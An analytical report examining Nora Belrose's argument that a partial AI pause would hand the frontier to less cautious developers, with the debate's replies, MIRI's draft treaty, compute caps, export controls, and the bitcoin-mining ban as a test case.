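# Nora Belrose's objection that an AI pause would hand the frontier to less cautious developers

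## The 2023 debate on pausing AI and Belrose's argument

An AI pause is a halt, voluntary or imposed by law, to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power. Supporters hope it would give people time to learn how to make such models safe and to write rules for them. In September 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would do more harm than good. Part of the argument was that a pause enacted by only some governments would bind only the developers within their reach. Belrose expected the work to shift to less careful developers abroad or in hiding.

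People still raise this worry. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", giving as the first reason that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the passage to disagree with it. Also in November 2026, Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a pause by a single company against the blogger Scott Alexander, who three years earlier had agreed to sum up the debate in which Belrose's argument first appeared.

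### The letter of March 2023

The debate grew out of an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent auditors would check compliance. The pause had to be public and verifiable and had to "include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories in an early report, and pointed out that the letter did not explain how the pause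 would be verified.

The proposed pause would have applied to only part of AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a ban lasting until developers can build provably safe AI under democratic control, proposes a similar limit. Its ban would cover only the largest general-purpose systems, and almost all existing AI would stay legal. These systems are usually called frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached.

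Nobody can test a model's capability before the model exists, so a pause needs a quantity that regulators can check beforehand. The common choice is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ of them. The Future of Life Institute called a training run's total computation a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

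A second choice is whether the pause is global or partial. A global pause binds every country able to build frontier models, while a partial pause binds only some of those countries or companies. The letter called for a pause that included all key actors, but its fallback, a moratorium by governments, did not specify which governments. Asked whether other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may prove uncontrollable. The point about six months doesn't apply to a ban that lasts until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Such a ban has no fixed end, so the size of the lead over other countries matters a great deal.

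Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to a place with looser rules. Shipowners do this when they register their vessels in countries with few requirements. Belrose describes the same effect for AI without using the term.

### The forum debate of September 2023

No major lab had paused by the end of the six months. On 16 September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on risks from AI, opened a debate on whether a pause was worth campaigning for. Eleven people had agreed to take part, two of them anonymously. David Manheim would describe how a pause might work, Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy would propose a concrete policy, and Belrose would set out the risks. The others would then post, one a day. They included Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence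 Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

At the time, Belrose led research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, at the non-profit research group EleutherAI. She was more hopeful about alignment than many on the forum, though she did not dismiss the danger. Her post makes three arguments against a pause. The first is that a pause would make alignment research worse, since researchers could test ideas only on weaker models. The second is that it would create a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The third, which is the subject of this report, is that a pause would push AI development underground and abroad.

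### The argument, step by step

The reasoning for this third claim runs across two parts of the post and finishes in a list of predicted consequences. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. The pause to judge is the one governments would really enact, whatever the ideal might be.
2. That pause would not be global.
3. AI would keep improving outside it.
4. Some of the forbidden work would therefore move out of the pause's reach.
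5. The developers who gained by the move would be less careful than those who stopped.
6. Their progress would set a deadline that forces the pause to end, perhaps abruptly.

Belrose concludes that a pause by the United States and many of its allies would be more dangerous than no pause.

Belrose begins with a rule for comparing policies. She separates the pause one would "magically impose on the world" from the pause that existing governments are most likely to adopt if campaigners succeed, and asks readers to judge the campaign by the latter. That is a fair test of a campaign for any law, but it has to apply to both sides. A realistic pause should be compared with a realistic race, in which the less careful developers are also at work. Less likely outcomes count too. If a campaign has some chance of producing a treaty and a larger chance of producing a patchy national law, readers should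 weigh the good the treaty would do as well as the harm the law would do. Belrose also puts the burden on supporters of a pause to show that its benefits would clearly and significantly exceed its drawbacks. Readers who don't accept that burden will need more from the rest of her argument than a plausible story of harm.

Belrose most fully defends the claim that a pause would not be global, arguing that each country stands to gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. All the parties may prefer that everyone stops rather than that everyone races, but each still does better by continuing, whatever the others do. The pause would even strengthen the incentive to continue, since each country that stops increases the potential gain for those that don't.

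Belrose considers the objection that if advanced AI is likely to escape its makers' control, countries have no reason to race, because racing would endanger them too. She replies that campaigners will not persuade every government that alignment is so hard, especially within the three to ten years that many of them think remain. She adds that public opinion about AI differs widely between countries, with China among the most optimistic. This step in her argument therefore depends more on what governments can be persuaded to believe about the danger than on their incentives alone. She rejects the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent because AI would be far more useful than any poison gas, and instead compares AI to nuclear weapons, which the major powers rushed to build. She does not mention that most states later agreed to do without nuclear weapons.

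In the third step of the post, Belrose openly assumes that AI will continue to improve outside the pause "at a steady but somewhat reduced pace". She doesn't estimate the reduction, though it strongly affects how soon developers outside the pause would catch up. Suppose they are *L* years behind, measured at the normal pace of progress, and the pause slows them to a fraction *r* of that pace. If the leaders stand still, the followers catch up after *L*/*r* years. With a one-year gap, this takes fifteen months at 80 per cent of the normal pace, two years at 50 per cent, and four years at 25 per cent. "Somewhat reduced" suggests a pace near the upper end of this range, but the post gives no basis for estimating either the gap or the pace. By assuming a reduced pace, Belrose also concedes that a partial pause would slow the world's progress a little.

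Belrose expected a pause in one or more Western countries to have several "predictable negative effects", four of which would let AI development continue despite the pause. Illegal labs would spring up inside the paused countries and avoid detection by training their models remotely on hardware in countries without a pause. The least safety-minded researchers would go to work for labs based abroad, perhaps remotely from home. Governments outside the pause would court AI investment and research in the hope of leaping ahead. Legal labs would continue their work at home by exploiting the definition of a frontier model, for instance by training a model with fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

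Each of these is easy to imagine, and Belrose says the predictions are grounded in how people and governments have behaved before. But she cites no case in which developers of another technology moved this way, and she does not estimate how many labs or researchers would. She acknowledges that parts of the picture are probably wrong. The routes abroad would move the frontier only if countries that have not paused had a large stock of advanced chips and the owners let the newcomers use them. The post assumes both conditions.

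The fifth step, on which the charge of danger depends, is mostly assertion. Belrose says that illegal labs would "presumably" put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones, and that countries outside the pause would be less safety-conscious than those inside it. She simply describes the researchers who leave as the least safety-conscious. One can supply a reason for each claim. A lab in hiding cannot invite auditors. Researchers who think the risks are overblown have the least patience with a ban. A government that refuses to pause has shown that it fears AI less, or fears its rivals more. The reason about governments is the weakest, because a state may stay out of a pause through distrust of the other parties and still regulate its own developers strictly.

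Belrose's argument is also in tension with her own optimism about alignment. In the comments under the post, she described ordinary gradient-based training, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, as costing essentially nothing to run and as "sufficient for good-enough alignment". If so, a careless lab will get most of that safety too, and it matters less who leads. Asked what optimism about alignment had to do with the pause, she answered that it reduces the possible benefits of a pause, so the side effects matter more by comparison. That is right, but it also reduces one of those side effects, the danger of less cautious developers taking the lead. The danger that remains is the kind not caused by failed alignment. For example, an illegal lab or a hostile government could have full control of its AI and use it badly.

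If less careful developers are catching up, a pause has to end before they reach the frontier or it defeats its purpose, so the pressure to lift it grows as the gap closes. Belrose thought this would make a gradual exit unlikely, and the hardware overhang is harmful when the exit is sudden. She expected relations between paused countries and the others to be hostile in the meantime, with some temptation for the paused countries to attack the others before their research got too far. In a footnote, she added that the deadline depends in part on whether the paused countries share their safety research and whether developers elsewhere would use it. This qualification matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because if the followers adopt what the leaders learn during the pause, the pause can still serve its purpose even if the leaders lose some of their lead.

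Even if all six steps are correct, the conclusion depends on weighing two effects. On this account, a partial pause gives the world as a whole some extra time but puts less careful developers in the lead. Which effect is larger depends on how much the pause slows progress and how much less careful the new leaders are. Belrose offers a judgement, saying she feels "more afraid" when she imagines the paused world, but she doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

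### The second half of the objection

Many readers thought the post attacked only partial pauses, and several protested that they wanted a worldwide one. Belrose then added a note at the top saying that her opposition was "disjunctive", meaning that it rests on two reasons, either of which would be enough. She wrote in the comments that international regulation very likely cannot stop people from building dangerous models, so local pauses will misfire, and that if it could, that would also be bad "because of tyranny risk". She thought that preventing anyone anywhere from training a forbidden model would require something close to a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny. She counts that as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

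Belrose argues that a partial pause would move the work to less cautious developers, and that a global pause would need an enforcing power that is itself a threat. Showing that a worldwide agreement is feasible therefore answers only the first objection. Belrose offers little argument for the second in the post, saying she has no time to discuss the risk of tyranny and referring readers to essays by Barnett and by Quintin Pope, another participant. The objection also assumes that enforcement would take a world government, when a treaty with inspections might be enough. The two objections need different evidence, since facts about markets and borders can help show whether researchers and chips would move abroad, but not whether a global pause would lead to tyranny.

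Some supporters presented a national pause as a stopgap while diplomats worked on a global one. Belrose argued that calling it a stopgap did not guarantee a global agreement, so supporters had to consider whether a national pause would be worse than nothing if no agreement came. She thought campaigners would end up either pausing with too small a coalition or backing down.

### What Belrose does not oppose

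Belrose's position is narrower than the title of her post suggests. When pressed in the comments, she said that regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities "sounds good", and she backed economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers liable for harms connected with a sudden, runaway gain in an AI's abilities. She described both as targeted measures without many bad side effects. She was not opposed to the United States trying to slow other states down, depending on the details. She thought slowing AI in general, rather than a moratorium, was "a more reasonable position that's a bit harder to argue against", though some of her concern about overhang would still apply.

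These concessions limit what the objection can prove. Developers can also move abroad to escape a law that stops a model after it fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If Belrose accepts such a law, the risk of driving work abroad is not enough on its own to reject a restriction. The objection must then depend on how heavy the burden is, how many developers it would drive out, and what the rule achieves. Belrose is also open to slowing other states, and a country that can hold back its rivals lowers the *r* in the sum above and so can pause for longer.

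Belrose also leaned towards letting labs publish their research and their model weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough hardware can run. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of her argument, because publication also gives careless developers advanced capabilities, and does so faster than a brain drain would. She reasoned that spreading capabilities widely makes it less likely that a single AI leaps far ahead of all others. On this view, the diffusion of AI is tolerable, even useful, and the danger is a sudden change in who leads.

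Belrose republished the essay in October 2023 as a guest post on the blog of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who said that hosting it did not imply agreement. In that version Belrose softened some criticisms of earlier alignment research but kept the case about realistic pauses, including the assumption about the pace of progress outside them. A later essay with Pope, "AI is easy to control", concerns the size of the risk. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, "a tail risk worth considering". Belrose seems to have published nothing more on pauses.

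## The replies: a global agreement, control of chips, and better-chosen limits

Most of the people who answered Belrose wanted every country able to build frontier models to stop, and thought that control over AI chips could enforce this. Others proposed a limit loose enough for the leading country to obey it and stay ahead. Few of those who replied wanted one country to stop alone.

### Whether Belrose attacked the right target

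In a comment on Belrose's post, David Manheim complained of a "giant straw man" because she had argued against a temporary halt by some countries. In his own essay for the debate, he had asked national governments to monitor compute, make clear that existing laws cover AI systems, and commit to building an international regime. He shared her worry about a lone halt and had written that it "differentially advantages the least responsible actors".

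They disagreed about how likely the international regime was to follow, and Belrose said that using the word "stopgap" could not guarantee it would. Manheim replied that it matters how a treaty falls short. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, failed at its stated purpose, but he thought it still changed a great deal. He could think of few negotiations that had backfired, though he allowed that a weak treaty can prevent a stronger one.

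"Straw man" is too harsh, since Belrose turned to partial pauses only after arguing that a global one was unlikely. But the order of Manheim's steps weakens her objection. Developers have little reason to leave a country because it tracks its data centres and enforces its existing laws, but they do have a reason once it forbids work that other countries still allow. Manheim was unclear about when that would happen. He told Belrose that none of his immediate steps was a pause, but later said he wanted governments to stop larger and more dangerous models immediately, as a prelude to a global moratorium. The second version would mean a partial pause for as long as countries took to negotiate the moratorium.

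Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wanted a pause of several decades under a multilateral agreement. He argued that it hardly matters whether a halt favours the least responsible developers, because nobody knows how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. A responsible developer who built it first could not safely use it to stop others from building their own. At best, the developer would avoid destroying the world with its own system, which it could also do by shutting down. Belrose's objection is therefore weaker if alignment is as hard as Bensinger thinks, or as easy as Belrose thinks. A change of leader does the most damage if the difficulty lies somewhere in between.

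Bensinger says less about countries that stay out. He grants that someone will pursue the research in secret given the chance, and that relying on developers' word would eventually prove fatal. His post contains no plan for a state that refuses to sign, except to point to the policy agenda of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Belrose quotes that sentence as a sign of where a pause might lead.

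Holly Elmore also wanted an indefinite global pause, lasting until it is safe to go on. She disagreed with the opening lines of Belrose's essay, which put the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium. "You could have stopped here," she commented. "This is our crux." Elmore wanted AI companies to have to prove that their products are safe. Another commenter, Yonatan Cale, pointed out that much depends on whether AI is compared to new computer programs, which societies don't usually stop people writing, or to a more intelligent form of life, which they don't usually introduce.

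A burden of proof helps people decide what to do when evidence is lacking, but it cannot settle whether developers would move, and Elmore's case is weak on this point. She warned fellow campaigners that they would have little control over how lawmakers turned their message into policy, and she thought "Pause AI" was a safe message because it is hard to misread in a harmful way. Belrose objects that lawmakers could read it correctly, apply it in one country, and still do harm.

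### Enforcement through chips

Elmore's first argument that a pause could be enforced was that regulators would have few firms to watch. Nvidia had a near monopoly on AI chips, and few developers had the resources to train a frontier model, which took a great deal of compute. She granted that these conditions might not last, but saw that as a reason to start soon, while a pause could still slow the changes that would make it unenforceable.

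Some commenters proposed ways to enforce a pause. Greg Colbourn wanted chip makers and data-centre suppliers to build in detectors and remote kill switches that would stop any training run above the limit. Regulators would lower the limit regularly, as better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. MilesTS proposed inspectors with full access, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state that expelled the inspectors would reveal that it was breaking the rules and would face sanctions or worse.

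Gerald Monroe, the most persistent sceptic in the thread, expected states to cheat on any agreement. Monroe predicted that the United States would never audit its own secret laboratories and that China would not check anything. Yet Monroe thought the hardware was easy to find. Advanced models need racks of chips and a lot of power, so governments could list the sites and record who was running what there. Monroe doubted only that powerful states would agree to bind themselves. Both sides cited history on this question.

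Manheim cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow. Monroe answered that the powerful states had armed first, accepted limits once they had enough weapons to destroy each other, and made it expensive for weaker states to follow. A ban on advanced AI, Monroe argued, would require them to give up something before they had it. Monroe offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful technology, profitable or militarily useful, that the world had effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, but added that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind.

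The bans on CFCs and human cloning are not close precedents for an AI pause, because industry had a substitute for CFCs, at a price, and no army wanted cloned humans. The nuclear treaties are better evidence, but only for the modest claim that rival powers can inspect each other and most other states will forgo a weapon. Manheim later conceded, in a passage Scott Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued from the nuclear analogy. He still thought one was possible, because countries would want to preserve the status quo.

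### MIRI's draft treaty

The most developed proposal came two years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to which Bensinger belonged. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop work towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, for decades if necessary. They share Belrose's premise that if only the cautious stop, others will carry on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Their draft makes the United States and China the first members of an executive council and aims to bring in every other country.

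The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, must move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform some 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an owner just inside the limit would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer in practice. To find chips already in use, governments would use sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence services. New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make nearly all of them.

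Limits on hardware do not last if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is about twelve times the compute used to train GPT-4. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and lets officials interview researchers and monitor where they work. These provisions bear directly on Belrose's prediction that researchers would work remotely for foreign labs. Each state must forbid its own part of a project split across countries, such as when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

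States that refuse to join would get no advanced chips and no equipment for making them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, restrict its assets and deny visas. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they could attack the facility by cyber or military means as a last resort. A member that wants to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence.

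On paper, this closes most of the routes Belrose described. The draft is weakest at binding its two most powerful members, the United States and China. A short-notice inspection needs consensus in the executive council, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would have to rely on its spies. The draft also leaves existing chips in place to run today's models, so a state that openly broke the treaty could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and trust other states to respond in time. Their treaty would also have to achieve more than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, because they think even one superintelligence would be too many, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite that treaty.

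Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign an agreement. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of major training runs, and points out that a crisis or near miss could change minds quickly. This answers the charge that the plan is impossible, but gives little reason to revise Belrose's estimate of the odds.

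### A higher ceiling or a later pause

Zach Stein-Perlman accepted much of Belrose's argument but drew a different conclusion. Suppose powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2030 through a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. If governments capped training at 10²³ FLOP, developers would evade the cap and other countries would overtake those that imposed it. A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would probably avoid both problems and would still delay powerful AI.

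The 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could exceed the lower cap in about ten weeks at full speed, so anyone with half a million dollars could evade it. A developer would need about a million H100s to exceed the higher cap in four months. A clandestine lab could hardly obtain that many, and a rival state could not easily hide them.

But the higher cap produces a shorter delay. Developers held to 10²⁸ FLOP need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to match what 10³⁰ FLOP would have achieved. If efficiency triples every year, that takes a little over four years, against almost fifteen under the lower cap. Stein-Perlman's reasoning implies that the shorter delay is still better if it would hold and the longer one wouldn't. Since nobody knows how much compute powerful AI will need, Stein-Perlman suggested starting the cap near 10²⁶ FLOP and doubling it every year, which could work even if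 estimates of that compute are wrong. Starting in 2023, this gives a cap of about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, close to the one in the example.

Monroe pointed out that a developer could train a hundred specialised models just under the cap and link them into one system. Colbourn proposed allowing each developer one training run of that size a year and auditing its accounts for shell companies. Colbourn and MIRI would lower the cap as algorithms improve, to keep capability from growing, while Stein-Perlman would raise it and let capability grow slowly until powerful AI arrived anyway. Slower growth offers little to anyone who shares Bensinger's view of the danger. Belrose did not answer the example, although she had called slowing AI the harder position to argue against. Stein-Perlman wished somebody knew how fast China would catch up, and admitted that a great deal depended on it.

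The leader could also keep its lead by timing its pause well. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader continues until just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the most advanced models to study. It then pauses for less time than its rivals need to catch up. If the West were two years ahead of China, for example, it would pause for slightly under two years. A single leading company could do this without a treaty. But nobody can be sure when the danger is near or how large the lead is, so a prudent leader would pause earlier and for less time.

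Elmore had objected to delaying a pause until AI is close to superintelligence. She argued that a pause is most fragile at that point, because the next step after any breach might be superintelligence, and that campaigners cannot time a law that will take an unknown number of years to win. Stein-Perlman, in an email that Alexander published, added that the United States might notice China catching up and end the pause early, with the hardware overhang still available to use.

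### Whether the predictions fit together

Gideon Futerman doubted that Belrose's predictions could all come true at once. Some require a government that takes AI about as seriously as climate change, leaves hardware out of the pause, and lets companies relocate without much trouble. Others require a government so alarmed that it would risk war over a foreign data centre. Such a government would hardly let its own labs leave, and would put heavy economic and diplomatic pressure on any country that took them in.

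Futerman considered two defences Belrose might offer. The first is that each outcome is plausible by itself, but Futerman argued that she should then sound less confident about the list as a whole. The second is that countries might see AI differently, but Futerman replied that alarm spreads, especially when powerful countries feel it.

The criticism makes Belrose's full scenario less likely, but it does not answer her claim that work would move if a government enforced a pause half-heartedly. A pause could also begin that way and become severe once rivals had closed the gap. Still, a government strict enough to risk war would lose fewer developers than a lax one, so critics should not assume that one policy would have the drawbacks of both at the same time.

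### Scott Alexander's two accounts of the debate

Alexander's October 2023 summary sorts the positions into five: a simple pause of fixed length, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause that lasts until governments can vet new models, a total stop, and no pause. The organisers found nobody to defend the simple pause, even though many participants had signed the March letter. Alexander opposed it partly because the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey. This supports Belrose's claim that less cautious developers would gain, even if nobody moves abroad. The argument is strongest for voluntary pauses and weakens as enforcement improves.

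In the comments, Belrose had put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent if a global pause succeeded, and the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at 1 or 2 per cent. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship. He argued that treaties fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that voters would turn against a ban once it affected their laptops. This is an awkward defence of a global pause, because a ban too weak to threaten anyone's liberty may also be too weak to stop development from moving elsewhere. Matthew Barnett similarly replied that a ban on AI in the United States is not enough if developers can train in Switzerland.

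Alexander was more persuasive in answering the claim that "China will never agree". He argued that a government can open negotiations and sign only if enough others do, so a poor chance of success is no reason not to try. He made an exception for talks that would themselves create irresistible pressure to sign a bad treaty. Belrose's fear that campaigners would settle for too small a coalition falls under that exception. Alexander was willing to try a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise one mild enough not to let hostile states get ahead.

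By March 2026 he had lost patience with opponents of a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is an invented dialogue in which a supporter proposes an agreement between the United States and China, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America stops. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse, or sign and cheat. The supporter insists that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause, and quotes PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the protest speaker David Krueger, who all want other powers to stop too.

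The complaint is fair against people who ignore what the other side proposes, but not against Belrose, who named refusal and cheating as dangers. The phrase "almost nobody" also leaves out some of the supporters' own arguments. Irving defended a pause by a single company in an argument with Alexander later that year. In 2023, Bensinger had welcomed a halt by the leading companies because it might allow years to set up a global one. A surgical pause, too, could be carried out without a partner.

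## Whether frontier work would move, and how fast

How long the United States could pause alone before China caught up depends first on the size of the US lead. Estimates from late 2026 range from a few months to a year. Dario Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, refers to a lead of a few months in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026).

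The lead in chips is much larger. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Wang's figure is about seven. On those ratios, China has between a tenth and an eighth of the two countries' combined compute. Other countries' compute also matters, because Belrose expected labs to move to any country that stayed out of the pause. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the machines they could identify and China had 15 per cent, which left about a tenth for the rest of the world. Their data from March 2025 covered at most a fifth of the total, and companies have built a great deal since. Even so, an American ban would cover most of the world's AI hardware, and developers who left would have to compete for the remainder.

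### How soon a follower would catch up

If every American developer stopped, and the best Chinese developer were six months behind and progressing at three quarters of the normal pace, it would catch up in 6 / 0.75 = 8 months. The table shows the results for other leads and paces.

| Leader's lead | Follower at full pace | At three quarters | At half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
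| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

A leader that slows down keeps its lead longer than one that stops, because the gap closes only at the difference between the two developers' paces. If the Americans in the first example worked at a quarter of the normal pace, the Chinese developer would need a year to close the gap, and it would never catch up if the Americans matched its pace.

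The followers' pace is harder to estimate than the size of the lead. If Chinese models have rarely been more than a year behind, their developers must have moved about as fast as the Americans on average, or the gap would have kept growing. But part of that speed comes from distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain much of its ability without repeating the research. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

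During a pause the leader produces nothing new to copy. A follower could keep distilling the leader's existing models until it came close to their level, but would then have to rely on its own research. Parrack's figures give a rough idea of how fast that research would go. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. With nobody to copy, the Chinese lab would progress at a little over half the American pace. If it closed the first three months of a six-month gap at full pace by copying, and the rest at half pace, it would catch up after 3 + 6 = 9 months. It would then pull ahead slowly, since distillation helps a follower catch up far more than it helps it overtake.

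This supports Belrose's assumption that progress outside the pause would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace", at least for the first few months. After that, progress could slow much more. But a state that stole the leader's model weights could close most of the gap at once. Parrack regards the American lead as unreliable until the labs are secure enough to prevent such theft.

Researchers and money that moved abroad would speed up the follower. Wang attributes the flow of Chinese researchers to the United States to higher pay, talented colleagues and much more compute. A ban on frontier training would make the compute much less useful to them, though the pay might last because companies could keep selling their existing models. The researchers most likely to leave may therefore be Chinese researchers going home, who would find the move easier than the American dissidents Belrose had in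 mind. If their return raised the Chinese pace from 0.75 to 0.9, the eight months in the first example would shrink to just under seven. The effect might well be smaller, since the newcomers would share China's much smaller stock of chips, and investors' money cannot buy many more while export controls hold.

### How far export controls reach

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. According to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule meant to prevent this has, since 19 November, required a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

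The new rule would not stop the illegal labs that Belrose expected to train remotely on foreign hardware, because it applies to Chinese customers and these labs would be American or European. But it shows that Washington is willing to restrict who may use a chip after it has left the country. A government serious about a pause could extend those restrictions to any customer with a large enough training run. The rule is only weeks old, so it is not yet known whether data-centre operators will comply.

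The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to all the chips it rents overseas. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's pace would halve, and a lab six months behind would need twelve months instead of six to catch up with a paused leader. The report is weak evidence for these exact figures, because later releases might bring larger improvements and a company hurt by a rule has reason to complain about it. But it suggests that the follower's pace depends heavily on hardware that the United States can withhold.

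Smuggling weakens the export controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s ran in one place for a hundred days at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 24 times the compute used to train GPT-4. In practice the chips are spread among many buyers, and the wide range shows that their number is very uncertain. Smuggling on this scale could sustain a serious competitor, but it has not come close to giving China as much compute as the United States.

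The controls may also tighten. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants Congress to pass the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would help restrain China. The right-hand columns of the table apply if the controls hold, and the left-hand columns apply if they fail.

### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

No country has banned frontier training. The closest measured case of computing that moved under a ban is bitcoin mining, which China began cracking down on in May 2021. Miners run specialised chips that make vast numbers of guesses, and a correct guess earns new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where the world's mining happens from the locations of machines connected to several large mining pools, in which miners combine their efforts.

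In the Cambridge data, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 44 per cent in May 2021 to zero in July. The network's total computing power dropped by 38 per cent in June, then rose by a fifth over July and August as owners restarted some of the machines abroad. The American share rose from 17 per cent in April to 35 per cent in August, partly because the total had shrunk. Kazakhstan and Russia also gained. China's share returned to 22 per cent in September and was still 21 per cent in January 2022, second only to the United States. The Cambridge researchers doubted that so much capacity could have come back in a single month, and thought a good number of miners had probably carried on covertly all along.

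Both of Belrose's main predictions came true in this case. Work moved abroad within months, and nearly half of China's earlier share seems to have continued underground, even though the state had unusually strong powers to find it. The network had recovered by the new year. But the United States, which had plenty of electricity and settled law, gained the most. Miners went where they could get electricity, which was not always where the rules were weakest.

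The analogy with mining fails because the hardware is different. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, so a few in a shed earn as much per machine as thousands in a hall. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over fast links, and as much power as a small town. Such a cluster is much harder to hide or to find room for abroad. Miners could also ship their machines to almost any country, whereas exporting AI chips to many countries requires an American licence.

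In other ways, an AI ban might push more work abroad than the mining ban did. A lab's most valuable assets include its algorithms and its staff's knowledge, which cross borders more easily than mining hardware. A host government also has more to gain from a frontier lab than from a bitcoin mine, and might build the data centre itself. The mining ban is therefore good evidence that people will try to move, but only weakly suggests that frontier training would recover as quickly as mining did.

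### Anthropic's six-week delay

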